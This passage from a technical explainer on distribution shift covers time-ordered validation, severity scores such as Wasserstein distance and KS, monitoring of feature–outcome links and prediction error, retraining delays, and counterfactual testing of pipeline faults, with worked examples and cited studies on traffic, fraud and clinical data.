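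Because the features are independent, we can calculate each one's gain separately with the earlier formula, m(2G − m), where m is the learned weight and G is the average true weight in the period. For D, m is 0.80 and G in the validation months is 0.55, so the gain is 0.80 × (1.10 − 0.80), or 0.24. The table assumes enough data to ignore estimation error.

| Feature | Learned weight | Validation gain, months 19–24 | Months 25–30 | Months 31–36 | Months 37–42 | Months 43–48 | Test gain, months 25–48 |
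|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, late onset | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 | −2.00 |
| D, steady drift | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.56 | −0.26 |
| C, seasonal | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 | about 0 |

The features' ranking reverses between validation and the test period. An engineer who keeps every feature with a positive validation gain keeps L and D and drops C, but over the test period L and D together raise the average squared error by 2.26 compared with using S alone.

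Time-ordered validation still helped somewhat. Validating on the later months put the gain from D at 0.24, whereas a random split within months 1 to 18 would have put it at 0.64. The gain from L was 1.00 either way. Refitting on all 24 months before the test, as many engineers would, changes D's test gain to −0.19 and leaves L's at −2.00.

C's gain is low more because of the predictor's form than because of the feature itself. With the calendar terms C·cos(2πt/12) and C·sin(2πt/12), its gain is 0.50 in validation and in every half-year of the test, the best of the three. Letting the weight of D change linearly with time raises its test gain to 0.08. No such change helps L, because its weight was constant in all the data available for fitting.

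The −2.00 for L depends on the designer's choice of month 31 for the reversal, so it is not a forecast. If q is the share of test months that fall after the reversal, the average gain from L is 1 − 4q. That gain is 0 if the reversal comes in month 43, positive if it comes later, and 1.00 if there is no reversal. As with the two worlds earlier, keeping L is worthwhile if a reversal is unlikely enough, which for month 31 means a probability below one in three.

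With a smaller dataset of 100 examples a month, and normally distributed features and noise, the validation gain of 0.24 for D would be uncertain by about 0.07, and the gain of 1.00 for L by about 0.10. A gain of 0.04, like that from D in months 25 to 30, would be impossible to tell from zero.

### How far results on invented shifts carry over

Studies of image classifiers suggest caution about testing with synthetic shifts. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that robustness to synthetic shifts often behaves differently from robustness to natural ones. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) describes evidence that robustness to artificial blur predicts robustness to real blur well, but that robustness to the traditional set of artificial corruptions does not correlate with robustness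 to natural ones. A synthetic shift seems to be most informative when it imitates the mechanism of the real one.

Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2024) made a direct comparison for shifts over time in *Seq-to-Final*. They built five sequences of four periods from standard image collections, using changes such as rotated images, added red tint and swapped labels. Methods had to do well in the final period, which had few examples, with help from the earlier ones. They then ran the same methods on a real sequence of yearbook portraits, divided by decade from 1930 to 2013. The middle column averages the five scores from the image-collection sequences.

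| Method | Average accuracy, five synthetic sequences | Accuracy, real portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the final period only | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| IRM, which looks for features with a constant link, on all periods | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Train on the history, then adapt to the final period, last layer first | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Adapt the model period by period | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Joint model with linked weights for every period | 0.58 | 0.65 |

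Ji and colleagues conclude that their synthetic results are relevant to real ones. Their main finding does carry over, since training on the whole history and then adapting to the final period did about as well as adapting period by period in both settings. But the other methods ranked differently. IRM did worse than ignoring the history altogether on the synthetic sequences, yet it was nearly the best method on the portraits. The joint model did respectably on the synthetic sequences and worst on the portraits. A likely reason for IRM's improvement is that two of the synthetic sequences swap the labels, which leaves no constant link between features and labels to find, while the portrait labels keep their meaning. Ji and colleagues caution that their sequences don't cover every shift that can occur over time.

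The half-weight rule from the test with L, D and C holds for any linear predictor with independent features, whatever the source of the change. The sizes of the gains in that test apply only to the chosen settings, and a different onset or a slower drift could change the ranking of the features.

One way to narrow the gap is to invent as little of the shift as possible. Engineers at a hospital that has changed its record system know which columns went empty and how long the changeover took. They can replay that change on data from other years, with different start dates. This invents the date but keeps the real mechanism and affected features.

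## Which measurements reveal a harmful shift after deployment

A test built before deployment can include only the shifts its designer thought of. After deployment, engineers have to detect the shifts that actually occur by monitoring the features, the relationship between the features and the outcome, or the prediction error. Feature values are available as soon as a case arrives, but measuring the relationship or the error requires the outcome, which may take weeks or months to become known, so monitoring often starts with the features.

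In the two-feature model, these quantities are the distribution of U, its true weight g(t), and the average squared error (g(t) − m)² + 1. A change in the distribution of U does no harm while the learned weight is right, but it can increase the error once the weight is wrong. The size of a feature shift is therefore a poor guide to harm unless the engineer also knows how well the weights fit.

### Two ways to measure distance

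A *severity score* is a number for how far new data lie from reference data. A common one is the *Wasserstein-1 distance*, or W1. For two samples of equal size, sort both, pair the smallest value with the smallest and so on upwards, and average the gaps. Suppose a road sensor counts 100, 200 and 300 vehicles on weekdays and 50, 100 and 150 at the weekend. The gaps are 50, 100 and 150, so W1 is 100 vehicles. For samples of any size,

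W1 = average over all u between 0 and 1 of |Q(u) − R(u)|,

where Q(u) and R(u) are the values below which a share u of each sample lies.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, or KS, is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the shares of two samples at or below the threshold. Here the difference is largest at 150 vehicles, where the shares are a third of the weekday readings and all of the weekend ones, so KS is 0.67. KS has no units and cannot exceed 1. Once two samples no longer overlap, KS stays at 1 as they move further apart, while W1 keeps growing.

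### Nine shifts in road traffic

In the traffic study that documented the weekend failure of Chronos-2, Bishi and colleagues also tested whether such scores predict harm. In each of three datasets they compared weekdays with weekends, rush hours with the rest of the day, and one group of sensors with sensors elsewhere. The table gives W1 for each shift and the change in error of two forecasting models used without further training. The training data of both models are not public and may have included these datasets. The first two datasets record speed in miles per hour and LargeST-SD counts vehicles, so W1 is comparable only within a dataset.

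| Dataset | Shift | W1 | Change in Chronos-2's error | Change in TimesFM's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR-LA | Weekends | 4.3 | −2% | −5% |
| METR-LA | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28% | −36% |
| METR-LA | Other sensors | 5.5 | +19% | +21% |
| PEMS-BAY | Weekends | 4.2 | −51% | −48% |
| PEMS-BAY | Off-peak | 7.4 | −53% | −55% |
| PEMS-BAY | Other sensors | 3.5 | −20% | −20% |
| LargeST-SD | Weekends | 55.1 | +29% | +8% |
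| LargeST-SD | Off-peak | 142.2 | −34% | −35% |
| LargeST-SD | Other sensors | 92.6 | −26% | −26% |

In all three datasets, the off-peak shift had the highest severity score, but the error fell. LargeST-SD weekends had the lowest score in their dataset and the largest rise in error. After scaling the scores within each dataset and averaging the two models, Bishi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.47 between severity and harm (p = 0.20). The correlation was −0.25 for KS and −0.41 for the plain difference in means.

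With nine shifts, a rank correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study is too small to show that severity and harm are unrelated in general. But in every dataset, an engineer who investigated the highest-scoring shift first would have started with a harmless one.

The correlation is negative partly because quiet roads are easier to forecast. When Bishi and colleagues measured how much of its lead over a plain historical average each model lost, the correlation was close to zero (+0.02), though LargeST-SD weekends still showed the largest loss. The result also depends on the error measure. During off-peak hours in LargeST-SD, Chronos-2's error fell by a third when measured in vehicles but rose by 63% relative to the traffic, because so few vehicles were on the road.

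A change in the ranking of models was a better warning sign. Bishi and colleagues ranked the models by error before and after each shift. On LargeST-SD weekends, five of the fifteen pairs of models changed order, and the historical average overtook both Chronos-2 and TimesFM. In each of the other eight shifts, at most one pair changed order. Ranking models requires the actual outcomes, which a traffic forecaster has within hours but a lender may not have for months.

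### A forecaster that rescales its input

Bishi and colleagues also give a short proof that a severity score can grow without limit while the error stays the same. Chronos-2 subtracts the mean of each history from its readings and divides by their standard deviation before it forecasts, then reverses the operation on the output. Write m(x) for the mean of the history x, s(x) for its standard deviation and h for the network in between. The forecast is

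f(x) = s(x) · h(z) + m(x), where z = (x − m(x)) / s(x).

Now multiply every reading by a positive number a and add b.

1. The mean becomes a·m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a·s(x).
2. The network's input becomes (ax + b − a·m(x) − b) / (a·s(x)), which simplifies to the same z as before.
3. The forecast becomes a·s(x)·h(z) + a·m(x) + b, which equals a·f(x) + b.

If traffic rises by 1,000 vehicles in both the history and the hours being forecast, the forecast also rises by 1,000 and the error doesn't change, even though W1 is 1,000. If all the readings double, the error doubles too, so it stays the same as a share of the traffic. Bishi and colleagues checked this on the released models. Doubling a real history exactly doubled Chronos-2's forecasts. Adding 1,000 changed its error by 0.78%, which they put down to rounding, and TimesFM deviated by less than one part in a million.

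The proof covers only changes that affect the history and the forecast period alike. It doesn't cover changes that fall between the two, as when a Saturday follows five weekdays, or changes in the shape of the day. It also can't fully explain the nine shifts. When Bishi and colleagues computed W1 on the rescaled readings, which no longer contain level or scale, the correlation with harm was −0.56, no better than before. Predictors with fixed weights, like the one in the two-feature model, don't rescale their inputs, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

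Contrary evidence comes from comparisons between separate datasets. *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity Using Wasserstein Distance* (Chen, Mehra and colleagues, 2025), which Bishi and colleagues cite, reports a correlation above 0.60 between Wasserstein distance and the loss of foundation models. Bishi and colleagues expect differences in level and scale to make up much of the distance between datasets. If the loss was in raw units, scale would have raised it too, since doubling the readings doubles the error. The two findings are compatible, because a severity score may help identify which of several datasets a model will perform poorly on but still fail to identify which conditions within one deployment will harm its performance.

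### Shifted features, steady performance

The same problem appears in fraud detection. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained a random forest fraud detector on the earliest 60% of about 590,000 online payments and tested it on four later windows of 59,054 payments each. A KS test flagged 54% to 70% of the 376 features as shifted in each window, but the forest's AUC didn't fall significantly in any of them, and the largest fall was 0.004.

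Much of the contrast comes from sample size. With 354,324 payments in one sample and 59,054 in the other, any gap above about 0.006 is significant at the 5% level in the KS test. The largest gap for a single feature was between 0.16 and 0.23, so some features had clearly moved, but the finding that 70% of features shifted mostly reflects the large samples. An engineer who uses significance as the alarm will get more alarms as payment volume grows.

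Ozechi also ran an Isolation Forest, which looks for unusual cases without using fraud labels, and it did get worse on these payments. Between the first window and the last, its F1 score fell by 24%, from 0.27 to 0.20. The area under its precision–recall curve fell by 46%. The drop in the share of fraudulent payments from 4.3% to 3.8% can account for only a small part of that fall. The features that contributed most to its scores kept much the same order from window to window, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.83, so a ranking of feature importance would not have given much warning either.

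*When to Trust a PFN* reports four tabular datasets, on topics such as hospital readmission and credit default, in which every standard detector of feature shift separated old from new data with an AUC of at least 0.9, yet any fall in accuracy was at most 4.8 points. That is roughly the smallest fall that 1,280 test cases can distinguish from chance. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), images from two outside hospital sites differed strongly from those at the home site, but a tumour classifier did substantially worse at only one of them. The paper calls input shift an "unsigned" measure because it gives the size of a change but not its effect on the model.

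### Watching the link and the error

Where outcomes are available, an engineer can monitor the link between features and outcomes directly. Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, using cells in which a gene-editing tool had reduced the activity of chosen genes. Nobody had measured directly how well the tool worked, so they used a proxy label, the change in the cells' response between day 2 and day 7. The features were the amount of each RNA transcript. R² is the share of the variation in the label that a model explains, and it is negative when the model does worse than always guessing the average.

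| Training data | Test data | Feature–label correlation, training and test | R² of a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEK293FT cells, day 2 | HEK293FT cells, day 2 | −0.47 and −0.47 | 0.36 |
| K562 cells, day 2 | HEK293FT cells, day 2 | −0.28 and −0.47 | 0.33 |
| HEK293FT cells, day 2 | HEK293FT cells, day 7 | −0.47 and 0.00 | −0.15 |

The model's performance dropped modestly when the correlation changed a little and collapsed when the correlation did. Random forests and XGBoost also failed on day 7, so the failure came from the change in the correlation rather than from one type of model.

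Three rows are not much evidence for a warning system, and a wider check gave weak results. Across six pairs of conditions, the rank correlation between the change in correlation and performance was −0.24 for the linear model and −0.48 for the random forest. Both have the expected sign, but with six pairs neither is distinguishable from chance. The label is also calculated partly by subtracting the day-2 measurements, which probably explains some of the negative correlation on day 2. When Shoeibi and colleagues rebuilt the labels from separate transcripts to prevent leakage, R² on day 2 fell to 0.05, and transfer between cell lines did worse than transfer over time, the reverse of the first result.

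A simple calculation supports monitoring the link between U and the outcome more strongly than this experiment does. In the two-feature model, the predictor's error is (g(t) − m)U plus noise, so regressing its errors on U gives a slope of g(t) − m. With 100 outcomes a month, the slope is uncertain by about 0.1, so a gap of 0.5 between g(t) and m is five times the uncertainty. The same gap raises the average squared error from 1 to 1.25, which is easy to miss because the rise is less than twice that average's uncertainty of about 0.14. The slope also identifies the feature responsible.

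Error is still the quantity that ultimately matters, and tracking it catches problems that no single feature explains. But checking it repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. An engineer who tests for a rise in error every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 71% chance of at least one false alarm in two years. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) formulates the task to limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm while monitoring runs. It sets a normal level of error from data collected before deployment and counts only an excessive rise above that level as harmful.

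### When only the link changes

Any measurement computed from the features and a fixed model's predictions depends only on the features. If P(X) stays the same, the measurement's distribution also stays the same, even if P(Y|X) changes.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) shows that monitoring a model's inputs and outputs can miss a harmful shift entirely. Using the same payments data as Ozechi, Solozobov trained a simple fraud model on the first 30 days, then monitored 52 features, the model's scores and its confidence over five later windows. Adding noise to three features moved the readings away from normal in all five windows, whether or not some labels were also changed. Solozobov then left the features alone and relabelled a growing share of frauds as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate was 0.2%. The monitors detected nothing in any window, and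 their readings were identical to those on untouched data, while the model's F1 score fell from 0.16 to 0.008.

Solozobov lists seven kinds of indirect evidence that an engineer can collect while waiting for outcomes, and tests three of them. Some of the others, such as customer complaints, overrides by human reviewers and the first few reported frauds, are partial outcomes. They carry information about Y, so they can reveal a changed link, though late and with bias. Solozobov rates disagreement between models as a moderate indicator of concept shift. By the argument above, it can be one only if at least one of the models has learned from outcomes recorded after the change, since models trained earlier will disagree exactly as often as before.

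A model's confidence has the same limit. One popular method estimates accuracy from the predicted probabilities, so if the model gives 90% to a group of cases, the estimated accuracy for that group is 90%. After a reversal the model still gives 90%, and Solozobov notes that the estimate then tends to be too high, when the engineer most needs it to be accurate.

Recent methods try to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first one's error. The method of Prinster and colleagues (2025) adapts to mild covariate shift and raises an alarm for concept shift or extreme covariate shift. An error estimator should reduce alarms like those in the fraud data. But it learned what errors look like under the old link between inputs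 and outcomes, so without new outcomes it can't detect a change in that link alone.

### Waiting for outcomes and for a new model

The wait for outcomes varies by field. Card fraud comes to light days or weeks after the payment, when customers report it. Loan defaults take months, and some clinical outcomes take years. Early outcomes aren't a random sample, because customers report obvious fraud sooner than subtle fraud, so an error rate computed from early reports can mislead.

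Even after the outcomes arrive, it takes time to replace a model. *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, by Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues, examines the delays at the bank BGL BNP Paribas, which typically needs 10 days to obtain labels and another 28 days to check a new model and put it into service. The researchers replayed 1.1 million transactions from 5.6 years and compared retraining at fixed intervals with retraining whenever a drift detector raised an alarm. Evaluations that ignored the delays overstated the detectors' ability to limit the loss of performance by up to 39.86%. The percentage apparently refers to the gain over never retraining, because the scores are close. The best strategy reached a Matthews correlation coefficient (a score for unbalanced yes-or-no predictions) of 0.591 without delays and 0.587 with them. The researchers estimate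 that a difference of 0.01 affects about 3,000 transactions.

With the delays included, detectors that monitored the model's error accounted for 31 of the 40 settings that no other setting beat on both score and number of retrainings. One of these detectors did better with 32 retrainings than the best fixed schedule did with 136. When the bank could retrain at most seven times, a fixed schedule was the best choice.

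Simonetto and colleagues then applied the same 38-day delay to a public dataset on whether electricity prices will rise or fall, and no retraining schedule beat keeping the original model. With a total delay of ten days, retraining helped if it happened at least 12 times.

In the two-feature model, a delay can make retraining harmful. Suppose the engineer always uses the exact true weight from d months earlier. Under a drift of 1/48 a month, a three-month delay gives an excess error of 0.004, which hardly matters. Under the yearly cycle g(t) = cos(2πt/12), the average excess error is 1 − cos(2πd/12).

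| Age of the weight | Average excess error under the yearly cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.13 |
| 38 days | 0.21 |
| 2 months | 0.50 |
| 3 months | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 2.00 |

Ignoring U gives an excess error of 0.50, and using a weight more than two months old gives a larger one. Weights go out of date sooner when the cycle is faster, and for a weekly cycle the limit is a little over a day. Calendar terms avoid the problem because their weights don't go out of date as the seasons change. After a reversal like L's in month 31, each month of delay adds 4 to the total excess error.

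### An outdated model or harder data

Error can also rise because the outcomes have become harder for any model to predict, in which case retraining won't help. Iovine and colleagues account for this by using the ratio of an old model's accuracy to a newer one's. They propose averaging this ratio over several later periods, along with two measures of time.

- The *stability horizon* is the longest gap after training at which the ratio is still above a chosen limit.
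- The *drift horizon* is the first time at which the accumulated change in the model's accuracy passes a threshold. They ignore small fluctuations when adding up the changes.

On satellite images, a model that Iovine and colleagues updated year by year stayed above a limit of 0.6 for 5.1 years on average. Another model, trained with a different method, had almost the same accuracy in its own period (32.8% against 32.5%) but stayed above the limit for only 2.9 years. Someone comparing the two on current accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either.

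The drift horizon is less useful. It adds up the absolute changes in raw accuracy, so it doesn't correct for harder data and counts improvements as drift. Iovine and colleagues could follow each model for only six years, and they recorded a 7 whenever the threshold wasn't crossed. This happened for eight of ten starting years with the model updated year by year, so the common limit of about six years that they report for most of their models largely reflects the length of the record.

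All these measures need the complete record with outcomes, so they describe a failure after it has happened. To check for a harmful shift during deployment, one can refit a second predictor every month on the latest outcomes and compare its error with the original's on the same cases. If the noise variance in the two-feature model rises from 1 to 1.5, both errors rise by 0.5 and the difference between them stays near zero. If the weight of U has moved 0.7 away from m, the old predictor's error rises by 0.49 and a well-fitted new one's doesn't.

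### Changed customers or a broken pipeline

A feature can shift because the people it describes have changed or because the software that records it has. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Listening counts fall when subscribers listen less, and more of them will then cancel. The counts fall in the same way when a fault in joining two tables fills them with zeros, but the subscribers are no more likely to cancel than before.

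The two usual ways of estimating performance without new outcomes each assume one of these causes. *Importance weighting* gives some old cases more weight so that their features match today's, which suits a change in the customers. *Optimal transport* matches new cases with old ones and keeps the old outcomes, which suits a change in the recording. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured each method's error in estimating the F1 score.

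| What changed | Assume nothing changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the listening counts became zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method is accurate when the cause it assumes is the only one present, but worse than doing nothing when only the other cause is. When both causes are present, doing nothing works better than either method. The remedy is to find out from the pipeline's records what broke, and then test the model on old cases with known outcomes.

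1. Read from the records how often a join failed, how old a table was, or which version of a calculation ran.
2. Reproduce the same fault in the old cases.
3. Weight the old cases so that the features the fault didn't touch have today's distribution.
4. Run the model on the altered cases and score it against their known outcomes.
5. Repeat with one fault left out. The difference is the expected gain from repairing it.

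On twelve public datasets with simulated missing values, this method's F1 estimates were off by 2.6 points on average, compared with 4.0 for importance weighting, 4.8 for assuming no change, and 12.2 for optimal transport. On loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change gave the better F1 estimate (off by 2.9 points against 3.4). The researchers told the method which faults they had introduced, and its error grew when they concealed some of them.

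In a twelve-week illustration with real subscribers, five simulated faults and outcomes that arrived 37 days late, the size of a fault was a poor guide to the harm it did. In week 6, a join failed to supply profiles for a substantial share of subscribers, but repairing it would have gained little. A changed payment code mattered far more. In week 12, refreshing an out-of-date table would have lowered F1. The method missed the sharpest fall in performance, in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled. That fall was in the data before the researchers added any faults, and they didn't establish its cause. The method assumes that the link between the features and leaving hasn't changed, so it would miss any fall caused by a change in that link.

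### What each measurement can show for the three shifts

In the test with three changing features, L reverses in month 31, D drifts steadily down and C follows a yearly cycle. The predictor learned its weights from months 1 to 18. The table gives separate readings for each feature for months 25 to 48, assuming plentiful data and no delay.

| Measurement | Late onset (L) | Steady drift (D) | Seasonal cycle (C) |
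|---|---|---|---|
| W1 or KS on the feature | 0 throughout | 0 throughout | 0 throughout |
| Slope of the errors on the feature | 0, then −2 from month 31 | −0.32, falling to −0.80 | swings between −0.94 and 1.06 |
| Average squared error above the noise | 0, then 4 from month 31 | 0.10, rising to 0.64 | close to 1 twice a year, close to 0 in between |
| Old predictor's error minus that of one refitted monthly on the latest six months | 0 until month 31, then climbs to 4 by month 37 | 0.10, rising to 0.64 | −0.37 on average |
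| Counterfactual test of customers and pipeline | no change | no change | no change |

The negative figure for C misleadingly suggests that the old predictor still works well. Both predictors miss the cycle, but the refitted one does worse because it is always learning from the wrong part of the year. The error also rises twice a year when nothing new has happened, so each month needs to be compared with the same month a year earlier.

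The rows of zeros appear because the features' distribution never changes in the model. In real shifts, it often does. When the Boston hospital replaced its records software, the old columns went empty at once, and a KS test would have flagged them on the first day, before any outcome was known. In the Kyoto network records, traffic grew less like the training data over the years and the detectors got worse, so a severity score would have risen along with the harm. For the Dutch trains, the weather features shifted between most neighbouring months, so an alarm based on them would have gone off nearly every month, and people soon ignore an alarm like that.

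When only the link changes, Solozobov proposes checking real outcomes at regular intervals. Sometimes an engineer can get them early, for instance by paying analysts to investigate a random sample of payments. The sample size needed differs greatly between the three shifts. With 25 outcomes, the slope of the errors is uncertain by 0.2, which is easily precise enough to detect L's reversal of 2. Detecting D's gap of 0.32 in month 25 takes about 40 outcomes, and with 100 outcomes a month the average error alone wouldn't reveal the drift until around month 36. For C, 25 outcomes are also enough near the peak or trough of the cycle, when the gap is about 1, but a sample shows almost no gap in months when the true weight is close to the learned one. Only samples spread over more than a year can show that the pattern repeats.
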